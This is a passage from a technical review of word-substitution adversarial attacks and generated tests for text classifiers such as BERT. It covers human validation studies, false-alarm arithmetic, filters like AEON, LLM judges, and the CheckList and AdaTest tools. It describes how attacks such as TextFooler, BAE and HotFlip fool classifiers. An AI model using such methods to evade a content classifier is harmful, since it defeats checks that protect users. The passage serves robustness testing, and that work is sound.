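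The attacks' default thresholds differ too, so the survey does not isolate the effect of where the words come from. But sentence-similarity thresholds can't explain the ranking. BAE's is much stricter than BERT-Attack's, yet BERT-Attack's texts kept the expected label more often. TextFooler's default threshold is also looser than BAE's, so its separate check on each new word probably explains most of its place in the ranking.

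### What made readers suspicious

Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the altered texts they suspected, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words, or 52.38% when they knew how many to look for. They suspected 86.8% of the texts with the lowest clarity rating and 25.5% of those with the highest.

Texts with more changed words were less clear and raised more suspicion, but they were no less likely to keep their label. Changing one word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while replacing a dozen words with careful synonyms may not affect it. Readers' command of English also made little difference to validity. Native speakers gave the expected label to 70.7% of the altered texts, and people with limited English gave it to 72.4%.

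The grammar results look wrong as printed. According to the paper, readers found grammar errors more often in texts they took for originals, and found fewer errors when more words had changed. CLARE supposedly had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone, but added the fewest when they saw the originals beside them. A mistake in processing the answers would explain these results. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means the reader found no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as an error. If so, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, and CLARE wrote the most grammatical texts by either measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar has little to do with whether a text seems natural, but this reading of their data suggests the opposite.

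### Smaller tests by the inventors of the methods

The survey describes earlier human tests, most of them small, as too optimistic. By its count, TextFooler's original test used two judges, BAE's and BERT-Attack's three each, CLARE's five and PWWS's six. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which presents a newer attack, also uses a small panel of four judges.

Jin and colleagues had their two judges label a shuffled mix of original sentences and TextFooler's altered versions. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on 100 short film reviews and 85% of the time on 100 inference examples. The judges rated the grammar of the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

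The two studies give similar results on whether TextFooler keeps the label in sentiment tests. Jin and colleagues' figure is 92%, and the survey's is 85.9%, only three points below its figure for original texts. The survey's overall figure is much lower, at 71.86%. The studies also measure slightly different things, because Jin and colleagues compared one human label with another, so a mistake in the dataset could not lower their figure.

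Human readers disagree about how well generated sentences keep the original meaning. Jin and colleagues' judges rated each altered sentence as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original, and the film reviews averaged 0.91. In the survey, TextFooler averaged 2.47 for meaning on a scale from 1 to 4, or 0.49 when rescaled to 0–1. Part of the gap probably comes from the different questions the two groups were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The survey asked directly whether the meaning was preserved.

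The texts also differed in how heavily they had been changed. TextFooler changed an average of 14.9% of the words in the film reviews that Jin and colleagues sampled from. In the part of the survey about meaning, roughly two-thirds of the TextFooler ratings were for texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. The survey sampled evenly by size of change, which gives heavy changes more weight than they have in TextFooler's ordinary output.

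Li and colleagues evaluated CLARE differently, asking crowdworkers to compare its output with TextFooler's on 300 news articles where both methods had succeeded. The crowdworkers chose which altered version was closer to the original and which was more fluent. This comparison can show that one method beats another, but both versions may still have lost the original meaning. The human ratings of GYC were similarly limited because they covered only one rival method. News is also an easier test for a masked language model than reviews are, because a football story is still a sports story after its verdict on the match is reversed.

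### Keeping the meaning is harder than keeping the label

Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge single-word replacements made by four attacks. For each attack, the crowdworkers saw 100 pairs of old and new words without context and 100 replacements in 11-word fragments. They rated their agreement that each change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

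| Attack | Average, word pairs alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the survey. Showing readers the context hurts PWWS most, as one would expect of a method that picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It slightly helps the masked-model attacks, because their words at least fit the sentence.

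An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the changes in a text would be acceptable. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words and s is the share of replacements that pass, then

P(all acceptable) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × sⁱ

For TextFooler, s is about 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of passing with one replacement, about 6% with two, and about 1.4% with three. Averaged over the attacks, the estimated chance is around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

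The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text when several words have changed. But acceptable replacements may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, in which case more texts would pass than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's texts would pass.

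A simpler reason the 96% to 99% is not a false-alarm rate is that an invariance test requires only that the label stay the same. TextFooler's changes can fail nearly every test of meaning and still keep the expected label about as often as unaltered text does. Most of these changes would be harmful only in a task that depends on exact meaning, such as detecting duplicate questions.

Automatic similarity scores miss much of this loss of meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a contest for generating adversarial texts. Human judges found that only 11% of the entry's examples preserved the original meaning, far below what the automatic scores had suggested. The texts averaged six sentences, so the meaning of one sentence could change while the rest kept the overall score high.

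### Ratings of a gradient method

The survey left out HotFlip because it did not work with the classifiers used there. In *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers rated a version of HotFlip that swaps whole words, along with TextFooler and TYC, a second gradient method. TYC moves a word's embedding in the direction that makes the classifier perform worse, then substitutes the nearest real word.

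Stronger attacks usually do more damage to the text, so Xu and colleagues compared the methods at matched strength. The weak setting lowered a Yelp classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 90%, and the strong setting lowered it to about 70%. The crowdworkers saw 50 altered texts for each method and setting. They judged whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or unclear.

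HotFlip needed only one swap per review to reach the weak setting, and the resulting texts read almost as naturally as the originals. They were still poor paraphrases, despite a BLEU score of 92.6 out of 100 against the originals. At the strong setting, fluency suffered too. Of the three methods, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases of short Yelp reviews, and TYC did worst on meaning and fluency.

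Xu and colleagues conclude that all three methods partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the text to fool the classifier. This is unsurprising for HotFlip, because its formula doesn't account for meaning. The study is small and its classifier was an older type of network with word embeddings, so it supports the general complaint better than any precise ranking of HotFlip against TextFooler.

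### When people write the substitutions

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people could make better word substitutions than algorithms. They asked 43 crowdworkers to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel film reviews by replacing individual words. The screen showed the classifier's prediction after every change and coloured the words that most affected its prediction. The workers succeeded on 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve both.

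The researchers then ran four attacks on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer.

| Who chose the words | Success rate, % | Label kept, successful attempts, % | Label kept, unsuccessful attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 90 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2 | 86 | 98 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 100 (one text) |
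| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 97 |
| PSO | 100.0 | 82 | – |

People did worse than every algorithm at keeping the label, even though they were told to keep it. Changing the opinion may have been the easiest way for them to change the classifier's answer, as it is for the algorithms. People needed far fewer queries to the classifier, though, averaging 10.9 for each valid success, compared with 293 for BAE, 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO.

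One review called a film "one of the dullest movies". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", PSO changed it to "deepest", and BAE changed it to the word fragment "liest". The classifier switched to positive each time. Readers still rated all three versions as very negative, because the rest of the sentence says it "boggles the mind" how stars could take part in such a film. These are real classifier errors, even though none of the replacements means "dullest".

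BAE keeps the label 82% of the time here, compared with 55.4% in the survey. The film reviews were full-length, and reviewers state their opinion several times in a long review, so reversing one word rarely changes the overall sentiment. Mozes and colleagues also excluded 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, meaning neither positive nor negative. Counting those as lost labels would lower the figures.

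### Why failures contain so many false alarms

In Mozes and colleagues' results, successful attempts kept the label less often than unsuccessful ones for every method that had more than one text in both groups. An example with invented numbers shows how much looking only at the classifier's failures raises the share of invalid tests.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 invariance tests, and in 100 of them the change to the sentence has altered the correct label. The model gives the new, correct label in 90 of these, but the tests count any label other than the old one as a failure, so they report 90 false alarms. On the other 900 tests, the model makes 45 real errors. The tester therefore sees 135 failures, two-thirds of which are false alarms, although only 10% of the tests were invalid.

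The reported failure rate is 13.5%, but the model made 55 errors, or 5.5%. The reported rate excludes ten of those errors because the model passed ten invalid tests by wrongly keeping the old label.

In general, let v be the share of invalid tests, a the model's accuracy on them and e its error rate on valid ones. Then

share of failures that are false alarms = v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × e)

With v at 10% and a at 90%, the result depends heavily on how good the model is:

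| Error rate on valid tests | Real failures | False alarms | False alarms among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 91% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |

The same tests thus look worse as classifiers improve. A generator that was good enough for the models of 2019 may give mostly false alarms on a better classifier.

The calculation also can't be reversed without knowing e. Suppose a study finds that 28% of the sentences that fooled a classifier have the wrong expected label, and the classifier labels invalid tests correctly 90% of the time. If it errs on 5% of valid tests, only about 2% of all the generated tests were invalid. If it errs on half of them, about 18% were. A study that shows readers only successful attacks therefore can't establish how many of a generator's sentences are valid, or how often a tester who kept every sentence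 would be misled.

Mozes and colleagues report figures for both successful and unsuccessful attacks, which allows a rough estimate of the share of all final texts that kept their label. BAE succeeded on 43.0% of the reviews, so weighting the two groups by size gives about 91% for all its final texts, compared with 82% for its successes alone. For the genetic attack, the figures are 93% and 86%. Even these texts are not random samples of what the methods can write, because unsuccessful attacks also select the most damaging words they can find.

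Selection may account for some of the differences between studies. The share of BAE's successes that kept their label was 82% here, 55.4% in the survey and 39.75% in TextGrad's test, which used only seeds on which both attacks had succeeded. Selection may also explain why HotFlip's texts in *Elephant in the Room* kept their sentiment more often at the strong setting than at the weak one. When an attack changes few of the classifier's answers, texts whose sentiment really was reversed can make up a large share of its successes.

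It might also explain BAE's low rank in the survey, since BAE seldom succeeds at its default threshold and its few successes could be mostly reversals. But the argument doesn't work for CLARE. In Li and colleagues' experiments, CLARE changed BERT's answer on 79.7% of Yelp reviews and TextFooler on 77.0%. With success rates so close, the 30-point difference in label validity more likely comes from the words the two methods choose.

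Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) selected examples most strictly, to build the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to sentiment, duplicate-question and inference tasks, then discarded any automatically generated word-level example that did not also fool two further models or that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and at least four chose the original label for only about 10% of them.

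That is lower than guessing would give on a task with two labels, where five coin tosses produce four or more votes for the original label 19% of the time, so strict voting alone can't explain it. Requiring an example to fool three models also favours invalid tests, because when the true label has changed, a model that classifies the example correctly is counted as fooled. If each model erred independently on 5% of valid tests, one valid test in 8,000 would fool all three, while 73% of invalid tests would do so at 90% accuracy. Real models share many of their errors, so the true imbalance is much smaller, but it still favours invalid tests. The finding that about 90% of the examples were invalid or ambiguous therefore applies only to examples that passed this filter.

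Some recent work replaces the human readers with a language model but still samples sentences in the same way. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o labelled short film reviews that had fooled BERT. Five attacks scored between 60.61% and 66.20% on the paper's measure of label consistency, compared with GPT-4o's accuracy of 91.5% on the original reviews. The drop is similar to those for the weaker methods in the survey, and it is equally limited as evidence about all the sentences those attacks could generate.

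### Four methods on the same comments

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* gives ratings that don't depend on whether a classifier failed. The researchers took 200 harmless online comments that mention Islam and tried to remove every such reference without changing anything else, so a toxicity classifier should give both versions the same label. They compared four methods: deleting words on a list, replacing them with words from a list, Polyjuice, and a prompted language model with 137 billion parameters. They showed the language model a few worked examples of other rewriting tasks, then asked it to make the text "not about Muslims".

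Polyjuice and the language model produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and an automatic filter chose one. Raters then judged whether that version was fluent, free of references to Islam, still harmless and close enough in meaning to the original. The table gives the percentage that met each condition, and the last column gives the percentage that met all of them.

| Method | Texts rated | Fluent | References removed | Same label | All conditions |
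|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Word list | 200 | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| Prompted model | 191 | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

All four methods kept the label far more often than BAE or CLARE did in the sentiment survey, mainly because the tasks differ. A harmless comment about one religion usually stays harmless when it is changed to be about another, but a review's sentiment depends on the words that attacks tend to change. Polyjuice's main problem was that it left the references in. None of its codes is for removing a topic, and placing blanks in the right spots didn't make up for that.

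The word list clearly beat the prompted model only on comments about Islam. On comments about Judaism, the word list succeeded on 50% and the prompted model on 50.5%; on those about gay and bisexual people, 50% and 48.5%; and on those about transgender people, 35% and 36.4%. The word list had only 20 comments per topic, so each comment changes its success rate by five percentage points. Part of the difficulty is that people rarely name the majority group. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" still refers to the subject of transgender people, because writers rarely call athletes cisgender in other contexts.

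The filter also limited the prompted model's success rate. For 200 comments where the chosen version failed, one rater found a plausible version further down the list in 105 cases. Choosing those would have raised the model's overall success rate to 75%. The raters were three of the paper's authors, which is a weakness, though they did not know which method had written each text.

The prompted model could also make several matching changes at once. In a comment about headscarves, it replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes and changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". A word list can do this only if someone has thought of every pair in advance.

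When the researchers ran the successful versions through Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, the average score fell by 0.08 for the word list and by 0.15 for the prompted model. The word list had replaced Islam with Christianity, so if the classifier treats any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity, most of that bias affects the scores of both versions and doesn't show up in the comparison.

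## Filtering out invalid tests

Human readers can catch invalid tests, but this takes time and money. For *AEON* (2022), Huang, He and colleagues paid 150 people a total of £300 to judge 500 of the 3,262 failures their experiment reported. A program that filtered out invalid tests would save most of that work, but it can let an invalid test through or discard a valid one that the classifier gets wrong. Stricter settings usually reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

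### Stricter limits on TextFooler

Most attacks filter their output by limiting how much a word or sentence may differ from the original. Morris and colleagues checked how well these limits worked for TextFooler and the genetic attack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten people rated each example on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They set 4 ("agree") as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

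They also ran the texts through LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people seldom make. A plural after "a", as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, using human ratings to set the limits. A new word had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one in the counter-fitted embeddings, compared with the limit of 0.5 they report for the original TextFooler. For whole sentences, they tried five similarity limits between 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. These sentence scores come from a BERT encoder, so they are not comparable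 with the Universal Sentence Encoder thresholds of other attacks. The stricter version also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that added a grammar error.

The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 for long film reviews and 4.18 for short ones, but only to 3.94 for Yelp. The altered texts also became harder to spot. People's accuracy at telling real short film reviews from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

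The table breaks down the fall in the attack's success rate against BERT, from over 80% to under 20%. It also gives the success rates after the researchers removed one limit at a time. All figures are percentages. SNLI and MNLI are inference datasets.

| Version of TextFooler | Long film reviews | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
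| Strict | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Strict, no grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Strict, no sentence limit | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Strict, no word limit | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The word limit caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of long film reviews, slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though every altered review had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. Switching to a better search method, a genetic search, under the strict limits raised the success rate on short reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and needed 4,432 queries per review instead of 27.

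Some of the remaining failures are clear classifier errors. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films". But Morris and colleagues asked their raters about meaning, not labels, so their study doesn't show how many false alarms the stricter limits prevented.

### How many reported errors were real

Huang and colleagues did ask human judges about labels. They generated 8,000 tests with four techniques: a genetic attack, BAE, PSO and CheckList's random changes. Each technique altered 400 seeds from each of five datasets, covering sentiment, inference and duplicate questions. The BERT classifiers failed 3,262 of the tests (40.8%). The researchers drew 100 of these failures per dataset, and three native English speakers with university degrees judged each one.

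In 44% of the 500 cases, the readers' majority label differed from the expected label, so these cases were false alarms. The readers rated 71% as not keeping the original's meaning and 57% as unnatural, and only 15% had neither fault. The paper's abstract applies the 44% to generated tests in general, but the sample contains only failures, which raises the share of invalid tests.

The paper also misstates the number of real errors as 1,435 of the 8,000 tests. That figure is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The number of real errors would be about 1,827.

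The meaning changed in 71% of the sample, while 44% of the sample were false alarms. Even if every false alarm had changed the meaning, at least 27% of the sample changed the meaning and kept the label, which is at least 135 of the 280 real errors. A filter that detected changes of meaning perfectly would therefore discard almost half of the real errors along with the false alarms.

Whether a change of meaning affects the label depends on the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of changing "at home" to "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice". The sentence is a positive review either way, but when it is the premise of an inference test with the hypothesis "I went out for the movie", the change turns the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

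### Scoring the words around an edit

AEON gives each test sentence one score for meaning and one for naturalness. The meaning score addresses a weakness of whole-sentence similarity, where the unchanged words outweigh the changed one. BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, although swapping them can reverse a sentence's meaning. If sentence similarity were simply the average over the words, with unchanged words scoring 1, replacing "accept" with "reject" in a 20-word sentence would lower it only to 0.992.

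AEON finds each edited position and also compares a window of five tokens around it, two on either side. In the simplified example, the window scores 0.969, a drop four times as large. The full score is

meaning = 0.1 × lowest window + 0.2 × average window + 0.7 × whole text

Because the embeddings depend on context, the windows can also expose synonyms of the wrong sense. BAE changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in. The two words are near-synonyms only when "charged" has its legal sense.

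For naturalness, AEON masks each token in turn and records the probability that BERT gives to the token actually there. This resembles perplexity, except that BERT sees the words on both sides. The score is

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability

PSO changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" by replacing "powerful" with "terrible". The new sentence reads well and correctly passed the naturalness check, scoring 0.22 against a minimum of 0.21. But its meaning score was 0.58, far below the minimum of 0.87 for sentiment, so the filter rejected it. The minimums for inference and duplicate questions are higher, at 0.90 and 0.91, because those tasks depend more on exact meaning.

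A window makes a local change more visible but doesn't show its direction, so an unusual synonym can lower the score as much as an antonym does. Huang and colleagues measured how well each score separated tests that readers thought kept the meaning from those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the five datasets, AEON scored 0.75, SimCSE, the best of the sentence encoders they tried, 0.69, and BLEU 0.52. On duplicate questions, AEON scored only 0.63, while a measure based on which of the classifier's neurons a sentence activates scored 0.76. The naturalness score averaged 0.63, so it is a weak guide.

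### What the filter removed

Of the 500 failures, 44.0% were false alarms. After Huang and colleagues applied both limits, 26.2% of the remaining failures were false alarms.

They don't report how many tests passed, which leaves the cost unknown. But the two rates do show how well the filter discriminated. The sample contained 220 false alarms and 280 real errors. If the filter kept a share r of the real errors and a share s of the false alarms, then

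220s / (220s + 280r) = 0.262

which gives s = 0.45r. A false alarm was a little under half as likely to pass as a real error. If the filter kept every real error, it removed 55% of the false alarms. If it kept only half of the real errors, it removed 77% of the false alarms and 140 real errors with them. Both cases produce the same 26.2%.

The improvement may also be smaller on new data, because Huang and colleagues appear to have chosen the limits using the same 500 judged tests that produced the final result. They chose the limits by balancing correct against incorrect rejections.

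A suggested filter for directional tests reverses the similarity rule and rejects sentences that are too similar to the seed. This would catch rewrites that change nothing important. It wouldn't catch "I am very witty with the service", which differs from the seed complaint but isn't praise.

### Retraining with filtered tests

Another way to judge a filter is to add the tests it accepts to a classifier's training data. Wrong labels should make the classifier worse, so a good filter should produce a better one.

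Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 short film reviews in a training set. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples, and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to the original reviews and trained BERT five times on each mixture. The original version's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, but not by much, and the strict version's raised it slightly. One set was about nine times as big as the other, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number.

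Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' report that training on TextFooler's examples helped. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model on each set and happened to get a good one.

Huang and colleagues compared equal quantities of filtered and unfiltered tests. They collected tests that a film-review classifier had got wrong, then added either a random selection or those with the best AEON scores to the training set, in amounts from 5% to 25% of its size. At every amount, the AEON selection gave higher accuracy and made the classifier harder for PWWS to fool. With random tests, accuracy and resistance to PWWS both dropped quickly as the amount grew. This is better evidence that filtering helps, but they describe no repeated runs, and Morris and colleagues'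 experience suggests that a single run can mislead.

### Language models as judges

To use a changed sentence as a test, we need to know its correct label. Similarity scores only measure how much the sentence has changed. A language model can label the sentence directly, but this works only if its labels match those of human readers.

*Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judges and found that the best were unrelated to the rewriting model and had no training on the dataset. Wang and colleagues scored each kind of judge by dividing the number of times it came closest to the human flip rate by the number of times it was furthest from it. Unrelated judges scored 2.17 without training on the dataset and 0.54 with it. Distilled models, which share the rewriter's architecture but learned from a stronger model's output, scored 0.83.

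The choice of judge strongly affects which tests a filter keeps. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 45 news texts, and readers found that the label had changed in 36 of them. Phi-4, an unrelated model, counted 30 changes. A BERT classifier trained on the dataset counted only 14, although it scored 95.1% on ordinary news and Phi-4 scored 80.5%. Used to filter directional tests, BERT would have rejected at least 22 of the 36 rewrites with a changed label. On film reviews, where the judges usually counted too many label changes, such a filter would instead have let invalid tests through.

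Some generated sentences have no clear label. In an attempt to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". A distilled judge identified the conflict but still chose "business". A tester would do better to discard such a sentence, so a judge should be able to answer "unclear". The human labels in this study are not entirely reliable either, because participants were told in the instructions that the study was about predicting a model's behaviour from explanations.

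Wang and colleagues also trained BERT on 500 original texts plus rewrites labelled by each judge, and argue that labels from the judges that agreed most with people gave the best results. Their results only weakly support this. On news, adding rewrites raised accuracy on ordinary texts from 0.766 to as much as 0.881, but the best result used labels from the BERT judge, which agreed poorly with people. On the rewritten news texts that people had labelled, all 35 retrained classifiers did slightly worse than the one trained without rewrites.

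LLM judges seem to do better on word substitutions. For the five attacks compared in *LBA*, ten volunteers gave the expected label to 62.8% to 70.4% of the altered short film reviews, close to GPT-4o's 60.6% to 66.2%. On long reviews, the volunteers' range was 64.4% to 90.6% and GPT-4o's was 61.0% to 91.9%. The two figures for each attack differed by at most about four percentage points. However, the volunteers read texts from attacks with a larger query budget, so they and GPT-4o didn't judge the same sentences. The averages could also match even if GPT-4o and the volunteers objected to different sentences.

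*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how language models respond to altered prompts, reports that a judge model and people agreed 94% of the time on whether a change preserved the meaning. The judge rejected only 5 of 2,400 changes. When nearly every change is harmless, a judge that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.678, where 1 is perfect. These results suggest that a judge can confirm that a safe kind of change is safe, but they are weaker evidence that it can separate valid from invalid changes in a mixed batch.

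Such errors accumulate among reported failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), people checked 312 failures that automatic judges had flagged in two commercial models and confirmed only 19.

### What strict filters cost

The strict version of TextFooler shows how many real errors a filter can discard. Out of 1,000 short film reviews that BERT labels correctly, the original attack would find failures for 866 and the strict one for 106. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's successful rewrites. If the same share applies here, about 744 of the 866 failures are valid invariance tests, and the strict version misses at least 638 of them. Many of these read oddly, so a tester who cares only about natural text may not want them, but others are good tests. For example, one reviewer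 told people who dislike religious films to stay away, then added that "this could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT switched from negative, with 99.1% confidence, to positive. The strict version found no failure for this review.

Filtering on how well a sentence reads can be just as wasteful. *LBA* also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood each altered text. On Yelp reviews, GPT-4o gave the expected label to 92% to 95% of the texts but rated only 16% to 32% as fully understood. A filter that required full understanding would have removed at least 62% of each attack's texts even though GPT-4o gave them the expected label. AEON's naturalness score is biased against rare words. If BERT assigns almost no probability to one word, which could be an unusual name or dish, the sentence passes only if the probabilities of all its words average at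 least 0.525.

Cho and colleagues openly accepted losing some real failures to reduce the number of false alarms. Some of their tests compared free-text answers, so a program had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. They set its thresholds to keep 75% of the real failures in a preliminary sample. Wang and colleagues filtered much harder for the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark, removing an average of 85.8% of the examples for sentiment and 87.1% for one of the inference tasks. Such strict filtering may suit a benchmark that many people will reuse, where a wrong label does lasting damage, but it suits a developer looking for bugs much less.

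Strict filters also reduce variety, because most of them reward closeness to the seed. Changing "film" to "films" passes easily, while a valid rewrite such as "The service let me down" scores poorly on any measure of shared words. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) applies the same preference to human ratings. After automatic screening to save annotators' time, it accepts a text only if every annotator rates it 4 or 5 out of 5 for visual and semantic similarity to the original. Such a rule is likely to reject tests that would reveal faults that appear only when a customer phrases a complaint differently.

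A tester can avoid some of these losses by using the scores to decide which failures people read first and keeping the rest. To save effort, Cho and colleagues suggest starting with the kinds of change that produce many failures and few false alarms. If there are too many failures to keep, the tester can read a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate how many real errors the filter discards. Huang and colleagues could have reported that number, since they already had human labels for all 500 of their failures.

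## Bugs found and models repaired

Developers test a classifier to find and fix faults, so the faults a method reveals matter as much as the quality of its sentences. Failures and faults need separate counts because a single bug can cause dozens of failures when the classifier mishandles one phrase in a template.

### CheckList's two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment classifier. The team already tested the product on public datasets and on its own collections for negation and emojis, and added new examples after each round of bug fixes. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped program about 20 of them. Some tests covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou"), implicit negation ("I wish it was good") and complaints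 about something missing, such as air conditioning.

The team found many previously unknown bugs and planned to fix them in the next version. That is encouraging for such a mature product, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many bugs the team found, and there was no control team that spent five hours testing without CheckList.

Their other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people from industry and universities, all with some experience with language processing, spent two hours testing a BERT classifier for duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received CheckList's list of capabilities, and six received the list plus templates and RoBERTa's word suggestions. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives the average per person.

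| | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With the full set of tools, people wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as the unaided group. The list of capabilities alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. Adding the templates gave people about fifty times as many examples (roughly 2,700 against 50) but only 0.7 more bugs, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. The unaided group mainly tested typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, and none of them tested the order of events or whom a pronoun refers to.

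In this study, a "bug" is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Two tests that expose the same fault count as two bugs, so people who write more tests can also report more bugs. In the unaided group, 38% of tests found a bug, compared with 54% in the group given only the list and 46% in the group given the list and templates. Someone who had written none of the tests re-rated the bugs and reached nearly the same totals.

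### AdaTest: a language model writes and a person chooses

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave the job of thinking up sentences to GPT-3, a large language model. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

1. The user picks a topic that already contains a few tests, such as neutral statements about immigration.
2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, usually with the ones that gave the classifier most trouble near the end, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more.
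3. The program runs the new tests on the model under test and puts the likeliest failures at the top of the list.
4. The user reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into topics. The accepted tests then serve as examples in later prompts.

One participant's tests show how the loop leads step by step to a fault. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive, "I didn't think the pizza was any good" 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 0.94. A template could have produced the last sentence only if the tester had already suspected that its phrasing caused errors.

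Like an adversarial attack, AdaTest favours sentences on which the classifier seems to fail, so its suggestions probably contain many false alarms, which the user rejects. For example, GPT-3 generated a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not be classified as negative, and the user rejected it because "negative" is the right label.

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList when they tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2's suggestions for the next word. They had eight minutes for each task and started from four tests that the model passed. The tools had similar interfaces, and participants used them in random order. The sentiment classifier failed only 4% and 0% of Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier tests of the same topics, but participants still found that it labelled "I really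 liked this place" correctly and "I really like this place" as neutral.

In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political comments that Perspective API would call toxic. They first wrote comments themselves for five minutes, with the score updating at every keystroke, and then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found failures about ten times as fast with AdaTest. Practice must have helped, since AdaTest always came second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains at most a factor of 2.5, leaving at least a factor of about four.

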